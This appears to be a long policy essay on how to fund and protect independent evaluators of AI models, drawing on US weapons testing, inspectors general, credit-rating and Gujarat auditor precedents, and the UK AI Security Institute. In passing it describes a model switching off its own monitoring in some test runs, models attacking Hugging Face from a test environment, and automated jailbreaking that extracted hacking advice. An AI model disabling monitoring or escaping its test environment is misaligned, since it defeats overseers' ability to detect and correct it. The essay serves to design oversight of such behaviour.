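On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had employed 94 people, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, as Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported. He put Carroll Quade in charge of the office. Quade was then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, according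 to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*, so he came from a service whose tests DOT&E reviews.

Hegseth made a broader argument in November 2025, when he announced changes to the system for buying weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Troops waiting for a new weapon must fight with the old one, and if the old one is bad enough, a year of extra testing can lead to deaths. This is a serious argument against slow testing, but a less convincing one for having fewer people read test plans, since a short-staffed office may take longer to approve them.

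Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* that the memo also ended the office's use of contractors, who had filled gaps in its expertise.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a drop of 35 percent. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing or merged with others, and the Pentagon had cancelled some. GAO lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, though press accounts of the same audit start from 126. The recovery was uneven. The cyber team went from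 10 posts to 5 and back up to 9, while the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, often outside their own fields, and lacked expertise in electronic warfare. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to increase its oversight of a fast-track route for buying weapons, yet by February 2026 it oversaw just 15 of the roughly 110 projects on that route. Its staff warned that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires. GAO has not identified a defective weapon that reached troops because of the cuts, but such a defect might take years to appear, and DOT&E is unlikely to find it in a programme it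 no longer oversees.

Congress responded in December 2025 with amendments that require the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job and allow the director to bring in outside experts from federally funded research centres again. But the director must also ensure that testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A future defense secretary who wants faster purchases could cite that requirement against a director who wants longer tests.

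In the summer of 2026, the Pentagon took down 25 years of annual testing reports and moved them to a secure internal network, a decision Terrill (2026) covered that August in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. According to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة.. مخاوف من إخفاء العيوب؟*, the Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified details from many reports into a map of American weaknesses. The Biden administration had also tried to restrict the reports but gave up under public pressure. According to the same article, there is a proposal to cut the office's 2027 budget by two-thirds.

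The concern about AI is reasonable, because many harmless details can together reveal a serious weakness, but it is not a reason to withhold a summary limited to whether a weapon works. The law still entitles Congress to a version with no handling restrictions, a rule that Congress tightened in 2022. However, section 139 does not require the Pentagon to publish that version, so public access had depended on custom.

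### Inspectors general and their council

An inspector general is an official inside a government agency who audits its programmes and investigates fraud and waste. Federal statutes establish 70 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Congress created the first 12 offices under the Inspector General Act of 1978, because agencies' auditors had been working for the managers whose programmes they audited. Agency heads generally cannot stop an inspector general's audit, although some can on national security grounds. Inspectors general hire their own staff, have direct access to the agency's records and can issue subpoenas for documents.

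Inspectors general report to both the agency head and Congress, but their twice-yearly reports go first to the agency head, who forwards them to Congress with comments. By early 2026, the inspector general at the Department of Homeland Security had failed to post two of these reports in a row. FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office* attributes this to gaps in the department's funding and suggests that the secretary's sign-off may have added to the delay. DOT&E's route to Congress is more secure because the law requires it to send its annual report to the defense secretary and Congress at the same time.

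The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), which Congress set up in 2008, coordinates the inspectors general. All 70 of them belong to it, along with six other officials. An inspector general leads it, but its executive chair is a senior OMB official. CIGIE issues the standards for inspections and investigations, while GAO writes those for audits. CIGIE also recommends candidates for vacant posts and settles disputes between inspectors general over jurisdiction, but it can't tell any of them what to audit.

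CIGIE's peer reviews check whether audit offices follow the standards. Congress made outside reviews compulsory in 1988, and CIGIE's audit committee now runs the programme. About every three years, a team from another inspector general's office examines how an office controls the quality of its audits. The team then checks a sample of finished audits to see whether the auditors planned, documented and supervised them properly. It rates the office pass, pass with deficiencies or fail, and the office must disclose the rating in its report to Congress. The reviewers do not redo the audits or replace their conclusions. An office with a poor rating keeps its independence, but Congress and the agency have a reason to trust its work less.

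CIGIE is small. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) lists 31 employees, plus 53 temporary staff for a committee that tracks pandemic spending. Its training courses had more than 11,000 enrolments that year. CIGIE met all 12 of its performance targets, but the targets were easy. One required three activities on problems that cross agency boundaries, and CIGIE met it with presentations on showing the impact of oversight, on AI and on strategic planning. Meeting such targets is weak evidence of coordination, though CIGIE's standards and peer reviews may do more good than the targets measure.

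Members pay for most of the council's work, apart from the pandemic committee and a public website of reports. Each year the council draws up a budget and asks every inspector general for the same percentage of their office's funding. No single agency can cut off the council's funding by refusing to pay, and a small office can afford to belong because it pays less than a large one.

The weakest part of the system is the Integrity Committee, which handles complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. Its members are four inspectors general, an FBI official and the head of the government's ethics office (or a deputy). Between October 2020 and March 2025 it received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations, according to GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026). A low share of investigations may be reasonable, since anyone can complain and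 many complaints will fall outside the committee's remit. But GAO found that the committee did not consistently follow its own policies for taking in complaints, and *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that it missed certain deadlines in 76 percent of cases.

### The dismissals and the council's money

On January 24, 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in emails that cited changing priorities. He said such dismissals were common. Ronald Reagan had removed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981, but Congress has since required 30 days' notice and, from 2022, detailed reasons for each removal. Trump gave neither. Eight of those dismissed sued, and in September 2025 federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the president had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them, because he could then give notice and dismiss them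 again a month later.

By June 2026 Trump had dismissed nearly 20 inspectors general, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the dismissals, says that several followed reports critical of the administration and that many replacements had close ties to it. Newhouse also cites a study by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, which found that the average inspector general's office in a cabinet department had lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024. The drop in oversight reports could come from lost staff, vacancies or fear. The Project On Government Oversight argues in *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt to Defang Watchdogs* that inspectors general have learned to avoid attention, which is plausible but hard to measure.

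In late September 2025 OMB told CIGIE, the council of inspectors general, that it would receive no more money. *Trump faces GOP pushback over axing watchdog council* (Bogardus, 2025) reports that 25 employees faced unpaid leave from October 1 and that CIGIE expected its legal duties to stop. An OMB spokesman said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan and that the public would no longer pay for this. Republicans in Congress protested, including James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee.

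On September 30, CIGIE's accounts, which include the pandemic committee's, held $39 million that it had not yet committed. But a federal body can normally spend its funds only after OMB releases them, a step called apportionment, so contributions from 70 separate offices had not made the council independent of the White House. CIGIE survived the hold, published its accounts in January 2026 and had a new chair, Cheryl Mason, by the summer.

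In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee advanced H.R. 9725, a bill by Representative Clay Higgins that would abolish CIGIE a year after enactment. OMB would take over several of CIGIE's duties and write the standards for inspections, according to the committee's *Markup Wrap Up*. Supporters cite GAO's audit, and in the committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report* (2026) they accuse the Integrity Committee of significant failures. A group of non-profits opposed the bill in CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026), and American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) renewed the opposition in September. The bill has not become law. GAO's findings are a good reason to reform the complaints process, but not to let the president's budget office set standards for the people who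 inspect the president's agencies.

### Using these powers on AI evaluators

An AI coordinator could add all three checks to its control over priorities and money, but the events of 2025 and 2026 show where each check is weak.

| Check | What it would let the coordinator do | What the US version lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over inadequate tests | Refuse a plan that is too small or badly funded to answer its question | Staff to examine the plans; oversight of some programmes | The legal power to refuse |
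| Direct line to the legislature | Report a bad result without a minister's edits | Public access to weapons reports; many of the inspectors general who wrote to Congress | DOT&E's right to send Congress an unedited report |
| Peer review | Find careless evaluators without ruling on their conclusions | Secure funding for the council that organises it | The legal duty to undergo review |

The coordinator could often judge whether a test is adequate without choosing the test. In the earlier example, the loss-of-control evaluator saw a model switch off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 runs, or 3 percent. If 3 percent is the true rate and the runs are independent, the chance of missing this behavior in *n* runs is 0.97 to the power *n*. That is 54 percent for 20 runs, about 5 percent for 100, and 0.2 percent for 200. The coordinator could reject a plan for 20 runs as too few and still let the evaluator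 decide what tasks to give the model.

The power to approve test plans could turn into control over methods. A coordinator that dislikes a line of research could keep rejecting its plans as inadequate. Written criteria would help prevent this, as would a short deadline after which a plan counts as approved. An evaluator with other funds could also be allowed to run a rejected test if it published the coordinator's objection with the results.

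DOT&E's veto works because the Pentagon is the buyer and must by law wait for DOT&E's report before full production. An AI developer sells its own product and can release a model while the coordinator is still reading the test plan. Unless a law ties release to the coordinator's report, a veto over tests could delay only the evaluators. With 30 days between announcement and release, the coordinator would also have to approve most plans before it knew which model they were for. The F-35 program suggests that even a legal condition can take effect too late. For AI, the condition might have to apply before a developer uses a model widely inside the company, since the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face started from a test environment.

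Government evaluators would benefit most from reporting directly to the legislature. METR can publish a report itself, subject to its agreement with the developer, but CAISI works for the executive, which has already stopped it from publishing. A law could require CAISI to send its findings, unedited, to Congress and the Commerce Secretary at the same time, with trade secrets and dangerous details in a restricted annex. It should also require a public summary, which section 139 never required for weapons.

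Peer review would be harder to organise with three evaluators than with 70. To avoid any two reviewing each other, they could work in a circle, with the cyber evaluator checking the biological one, the biological one checking the loss-of-control one, and the loss-of-control one checking the cyber one. All three would still depend on one another's goodwill. An evaluator from another country could also take a turn. Reviewers would need the prompts, transcripts and scoring code to check, for example, whether a low score reflected a weak model or poor tools, so the access agreement with the developer would have to let evaluators share them.

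The checks also need money and staff that the executive cannot easily take away. Paying several years' grants in advance into an account outside the government would avoid a freeze like CIGIE's. Staffing is harder to protect. Section 139 already required DOT&E to have "sufficient professional staff" when Hegseth cut its staff by half. A minimum number of posts would be easier to enforce than "sufficient", although Congress would have to revise it whenever the workload changed.

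## Paying licensed private evaluators from a pooled fund

Many of the people best able to test advanced AI models work for private groups. When a developer hires one of these groups, it chooses the evaluator, negotiates the terms and pays. Under a pooled fund, large developers would pay compulsory fees but no longer choose their evaluators. A coordinating body would spend the money on licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs).

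This arrangement has advantages for a coordinator over the government bodies described so far. Private evaluators can offer higher salaries than a federal agency, and fees can rise as developers release more models. Money held outside the government would also be safe from a freeze like CIGIE's. The Foundation for American Innovation, which favours licensed private evaluators, cites their expertise and capacity and the competition among them. But competition improves the tests only if evaluators compete on accuracy, and a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one.

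### When the developer picks the auditor

Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual warning against letting companies pay their own evaluators. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid rating agencies to grade their safety. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to another. The agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities rated AAA in 2006 later lost that grade.

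How the agencies were paid was only part of the problem. They also assumed in their models that house prices would not fall nationwide at once, and an agency paid by a neutral fund could have made the same mistake. However, an agency that doubted its model would have lost customers if it had acted on that doubt.

Congress came close to ending the banks' choice of rating agency. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign an agency to rate each new security of this kind. The final law instead required a study by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the SEC never set up a board. A pooled fund for AI would face similar opposition from companies that prefer to choose their own evaluators.

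The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, leaves the choice with developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of oversight in it:

- controls that monitor models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
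- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will choose who checks them, and they will also help write the rules by meeting regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.

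The companies met a federal task force on December 3 and agreed, Reuters reported, to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may start work a month before there are agreed standards to check. The accord's main advantage is speed, since no US law requires an outside audit before 2028. The board committee may also protect an auditor from managers who dislike its report, but the auditor will still want the company's contract for the following year.

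### How the fund would work

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed a voluntary fund that would choose and pay evaluators on developers' behalf. They cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and overlooked signs of its fraud. Kalkar and colleagues propose a more detailed design with compulsory fees. They argue that developers should pay to have the risks they create checked, because they profit from those risks and know more about them than anyone else. US drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992.

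The design works as follows:

1. Lawmakers decide which AI systems need independent evaluation and require the companies responsible to pay in advance. Fees depend on the expected work, so a developer with several model families or frequent changes pays more.
2. A designation body licenses IVOs for specific kinds of work. An IVO licensed to evaluate classroom tutors, for example, could not automatically take on a cyber evaluation. The designation body runs no evaluations itself.
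3. A fund administrator collects and spends the fees. It belongs to the designation body but has its own governance, in which neither developers nor IVOs take part. A publicly accountable body approves its budget.
4. IVOs bid for an evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee with fixed terms rejects inadequate plans and compares prices only among the rest. The developer may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications, but cannot choose another.
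5. The chosen IVO runs the evaluation. If the developer withholds information, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The IVO may also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer cannot pass by hiding things.
6. The administrator pays in stages, for example when the IVO finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect and submits its report. The payment does not depend on the result, and the administrator does not see the findings.
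7. If the developer disputes a finding, other IVOs review it. A protected reserve pays for this and for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator can veto.

The designation body later examines some of the finished work, including a random sample, the evaluations with the highest stakes and any that attract credible complaints. If an IVO's evidence does not support its conclusions, the IVO must redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. An IVO that fails repeatedly can lose new assignments and eventually its licence. CIGIE's peer reviewers, by contrast, can only publish a poor rating.

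The coordinator would control money and assignments, set minimum standards for methods and decide which evaluators may operate. An IVO that depended on the fund for all its income might treat a hint from the designation body as an order. Kalkar and colleagues reduce this risk by separating licensing from payment and having a third body handle disputes over access. Licensing and payment would be more separate if the fund administrator were not part of the designation body.

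### A hundred million dollars in five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts without suggesting amounts. With the imaginary coordinator's $100 million a year, the division might look like this:

| Account | What it pays for | Invented annual sum |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations | $60 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, incidents and disputed findings | $15 million |
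| Shared methods and new entrants | Reusable tests, training and grants to new evaluators | $12 million |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations | $3 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | $10 million |

If five developers shared the cost, they would pay an average of $20 million each. That is within the range Koivula and Tlaie considered affordable. They suggested that a company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimated that a top company's contribution would be $10 million to $50 million.

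Fully evaluating every model would leave little money for each. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's releases, so five developers would release about 30 models a year. Dividing the core account equally would provide $2 million for each model, or about $670,000 each for cyber, biological and loss-of-control testing. The committee might instead pick the ten most important models and spend $1.5 million on each of the three risks, or $45 million in total. That would leave $15 million to check the other 20 models, or $750,000 for each.

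Suppose one of the ten is the model that switched off its own monitoring in 6 of 200 runs. Three IVOs are licensed for loss-of-control work, and the committee excludes one because a team member owns shares in the developer. The committee assigns the work to one of the other two and agrees to pay it $500,000 at each of three stages. On day 20 the IVO finds the six runs. The developer would like milder wording, but it cannot hold back the last payment or hire someone else for its next model. It can dispute the finding, and the reserve then pays another IVO to repeat the runs.

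The reserve could also pay for routine repeats of one in five of the 30 tests on important models. At the full price of $1.5 million each, these six repeats would cost $9 million and leave $6 million for incidents and disputes.

The fund still could not give this evaluator the two extra weeks it wanted. Kalkar and colleagues treat findings as evidence and leave release decisions to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers.

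The shortage of qualified evaluators would limit the fund too. If only two IVOs can test for loss of control, each can expect about half the work however well it performs, and revoking one licence would halve the country's capacity. Conflict-of-interest rules reduce the supply further, and many of the remaining evaluators share the developers' outlook on risk, as Kalkar and colleagues note. The grants for new entrants would help, but training takes years. In the meantime, the committee could let several small groups bid together and bring in evaluators from abroad. It might still have to cut the number of evaluations to maintain their quality.

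### What older funds and regulators show

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the main American precedent for the compulsory fee. Congress created this non-profit regulator in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to oversee the auditors of public companies. Companies and stockbroking firms must pay its fees, and the SEC approves its budget. The PCAOB shows that a body outside government can collect money from a whole industry by law. It is a weaker precedent for assigning evaluators, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the fees fund only the PCAOB's oversight of those auditors.

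The PCAOB's history also shows how an overseer can be compromised. The accounting firm KPMG hired PCAOB staff and used confidential information from them and a former colleague of theirs to learn which of its audits would be inspected. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to settle SEC charges over this and staff cheating on training exams. An AI fund would hold similar secrets, such as which evaluations it planned to repeat. Banning the fund's staff from moving straight to a developer or an IVO would reduce the risk, but would also make it harder to recruit from such a small profession.

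Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can go further than the PCAOB in individual cases. It can require a financial firm to be reviewed by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The firm pays, but the FCA can choose the reviewer. This power suits cases where a regulator already suspects a problem. An AI coordinator could use a similar power after an incident, while the pooled fund paid for routine tests.

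The Health Effects Institute offers some evidence that industry-funded research can produce findings that industry dislikes. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund the institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution. One committee oversees the research and a separate one reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the study, but the reanalysis upheld its main findings. This is only one case, and government money probably helped to balance the industry's influence.

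A voluntary fund would be less secure. Meta gave its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over removed posts, $130 million through a trust. The company cannot take that money back, but the board depends on it for further payments. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would have the same weakness, since a developer that disliked its evaluators could stop contributing.

### Two other ways to use private evaluators

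*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes regulating auditors without necessarily changing who pays them. A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB would act as an "auditor of auditors" and could withdraw accreditation. The government would give final approval to the non-profit's standards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before taking a job at a developer.

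They also propose four levels of assurance. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, an auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. The second requires more private information and a broader look at the company. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the methods for the top two levels do not exist yet. A pooled fund could also use these levels to tell the public how much a $750,000 check could establish compared with a $4.5 million evaluation.

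Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their eight recommended next steps don't include a pooled fund. An accreditation body would be easier to start than a fund, since developers could keep their existing contracts. It could punish careless audits, but it would have much more trouble detecting when auditors soften their wording or avoid asking certain questions. A fund that assigns auditors reduces their incentive to do either.

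The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers, is another possible template. The industry pays for it and the SEC supervises it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. That condition would give the body the power to keep untested models off the market, which a pooled fund lacks.

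It would also bring developers closer to the regulator. Public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the public members' interests can shift until the board no longer puts the public first. Kalkar and colleagues exclude developers from the fund's governance altogether, but the interests of its public members could shift in the same way.

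Nguyen and colleagues would use non-industry money to define what counts as safe and adequately tested, and developers' money to build shared testing tools. Under that rule, the fund could spend its $12 million methods account on common software but not on deciding what score a model needs. They also want long-term agreements that tie developers' funding to access to their models, including models used only inside the company, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Such agreements would strengthen the pooled fund, which otherwise relies on arbitration after a developer has refused access.

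### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on separating auditors from the companies they audit comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Under a court order of 1996, many polluting plants there must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Over two years they studied 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules:

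- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules during the trial, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. This suggests the difference came from the incentives rather than from a better choice of auditors.

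The plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants. This change was modest relative to the differences between plants, and the largest cuts came from the worst polluters. Honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them, in serious cases by closing a plant.

The trial supports the central idea of a pooled fund more strongly than any of the financial precedents. But it changed several rules at once, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. A coordinator that created the fund but left out the repeat tests might get much less honesty for its money, so the protected reserve should be one of the last accounts to cut.

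Some of the method would work well for AI. An evaluator can rerun the same test on a stored copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions may change between visits. The developer would have to keep that exact version available, with the same guardrails and tools. A bonus for accuracy is also possible, even though Kalkar and colleagues would not let an IVO earn more by finding more failures. Gujarat's bonus rewarded agreement with a second measurement, whether the plant passed or failed.

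The bonus would be risky while the methods are immature. AI evaluators have no standard method like the one used to measure particles in a chimney against a legal limit. If their pay depended on agreement, they might all choose the most familiar test, even if it missed the danger. An IVO could also follow its approved plan exactly and collect every payment, but learn nothing useful because the method was poor. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore have IVOs say when no reliable method exists and add requirements only as methods improve. In the meantime, the fund could use repeat tests to catch errors and missing data without treating every disagreement as a fault.

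Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants than with five developers and two or three qualified IVOs. An IVO might test the same developer every second year and still want to stay on good terms with it. But because the fund would assign the evaluators, the developer could not reject one because of its last report.

### What the laws and bills require

No US law described here includes the whole design. Kalkar and colleagues' survey of state and federal measures, which runs to October 2026, lists none with a pooled fund.

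Illinois has the strictest audit requirement. It covers companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, the bill behind the law, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. The audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor could approve a company's paperwork without testing how dangerous its model is. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

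The ban on pay that depends on the result prevents the crudest form of influence, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. Illinois charges large developers compulsory fees, each covering a share of the cost of administering the law. Lawmakers could extend those fees to cover the audits, but they would also have to take the choice of auditor away from the developer.

California took a voluntary approach in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must set criteria for IVOs by January 1, 2028, but developers do not have to hire one. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but here too the payment cannot depend on the result. IVOs must report funding changes that could affect their independence. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

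Connecticut will run a small pilot in which its consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). Verification is voluntary, and companies can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This gives them a reason to take part, but it also makes a favourable report more valuable to them, so the IVOs' independence matters more.

Two federal proposals would also require developers to hire IVOs. Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of June 2026, CAISI would license them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, a new Commerce Department official would license them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the IVO requirement would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in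 AI development spending over three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that about five companies would qualify. Congress was still considering the bill in late October, according to Crowell & Moring.

Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text of the bill, contains several of the protections that a pooled fund would need:

- The developer must give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
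- The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.
- The government can order another assessment to check a finding.
- An IVO can lose its licence if a model it verified proves inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

The risk of losing their licence gives IVOs a reason to be strict even though developers hire them. This incentive may be too weak to offset the developer's influence, because a serious failure might come years after the report, if at all. The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which might attract more firms to the work but would remove another reason to be careful.

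The FRONTIER Act could make a pooled fund harder to create later. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers about outside audits and verification of catastrophic risk. If the bill passed in its present form, a state that wanted to assign auditors and pay them from compulsory fees would probably have to wait for Congress to change the law. But the bill would also require GAO to report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry and to recommend changes, so Congress would have a regular occasion to reconsider who hires the IVOs.

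## One government evaluator with its own staff

A government could employ the testers itself and avoid the licences, bids and staged payments of a pooled fund. One director would set the priorities, spend the money, assign the staff and sign the report. UK AISI works roughly this way, and its record is the best argument against separating coordination from testing.

Suppose the imaginary $100 million went to one institute with cyber, biological and loss-of-control teams. When a developer announces that it will release a model in 30 days, the director can immediately move engineers between teams, with no limit on transfers and no need for anyone's consent. Only one team plans the test of whether the model can break out of its sealed environment. If the developer supplies a version without guardrails, all three teams can use it unless the access agreement forbids that.

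Secrecy is also easier, because developers and security agencies have only one group of people to vet and fewer organisations could leak a model's weaknesses. The staff test one new model after another, so they learn what a suspicious result looks like, and the institute keeps that knowledge from year to year. If a finding turns out to be wrong, the legislature knows whom to question. But the institute would be no more able than the coordinator to make the developer hand over its logs or wait two more weeks.

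### The institute's place in government

Rishi Sunak's government launched UK AISI in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of a taskforce that had spent four months building a testing team. It is part of a ministry, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. It gets access to models before release through voluntary agreements with the main developers. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

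In July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science department that housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office also took charge of getting the civil service to adopt AI. The institute's parent department therefore promotes and buys the kind of product that the institute tests.

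The UK's AI Security Institute has about 200 staff and is led jointly by a director and a chief research officer as equals, according to its advertisement for a director. By mid-2026, more than 100 of the staff were technical, and the institute listed priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. It also had more than £15 million to give to outside researchers, so it does some coordinating through grants.

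### Six times or eight times CAISI's budget

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. The two reports differ mainly in how they count CAISI's funding.

DSIT, the former science department, allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year (about $89 million at the October 2026 exchange rate). That is 5.9 times the $15 million that Transformer counts for CAISI, which consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund is paying over two years. AP counts only the $10 million from Congress, which gives a ratio nearer nine than eight, so AP may have used a different exchange rate or a rounder British figure. The lower ratio is a better comparison of what the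 two bodies can spend this year, but the higher one better reflects what they can expect once the loan runs out.

The gap is likely to grow. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that Britain's October 2026 budget gave the institute an additional £120 million ($161 million). If the government spread this over three years, adding £40 million a year to the £66 million, the institute would have £106 million a year, or about 14 times what Congress gives CAISI.

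### What the institute found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, but it may have had the model earlier, so testing may have taken longer than six days.

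The institute found Mythos substantially more capable at cyberattack than any model it had assessed before. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government cited the institute's estimate that the capabilities of the best models were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. A company planning its defences would want to know which rate is right, because the faster one means an eightfold increase over a year and the slower one less than threefold.

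Anthropic had restricted Mythos before the institute published its report, so the report did not cause the restriction. The institute's influence on developers is clearer in its work on safeguards. Its red team asks a model for dangerous information and, if the model refuses, uses an algorithm to send thousands of varied prompts until one succeeds. In spring 2026, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that developers receive the results, try to fix the weakness and report back, but he did not name a specific fix.

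Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and those Anthropic published with Mythos and a related model, Fable, list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some privately. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, which reflects well on its testers but also suggests that fixing one model does not make the next one secure.

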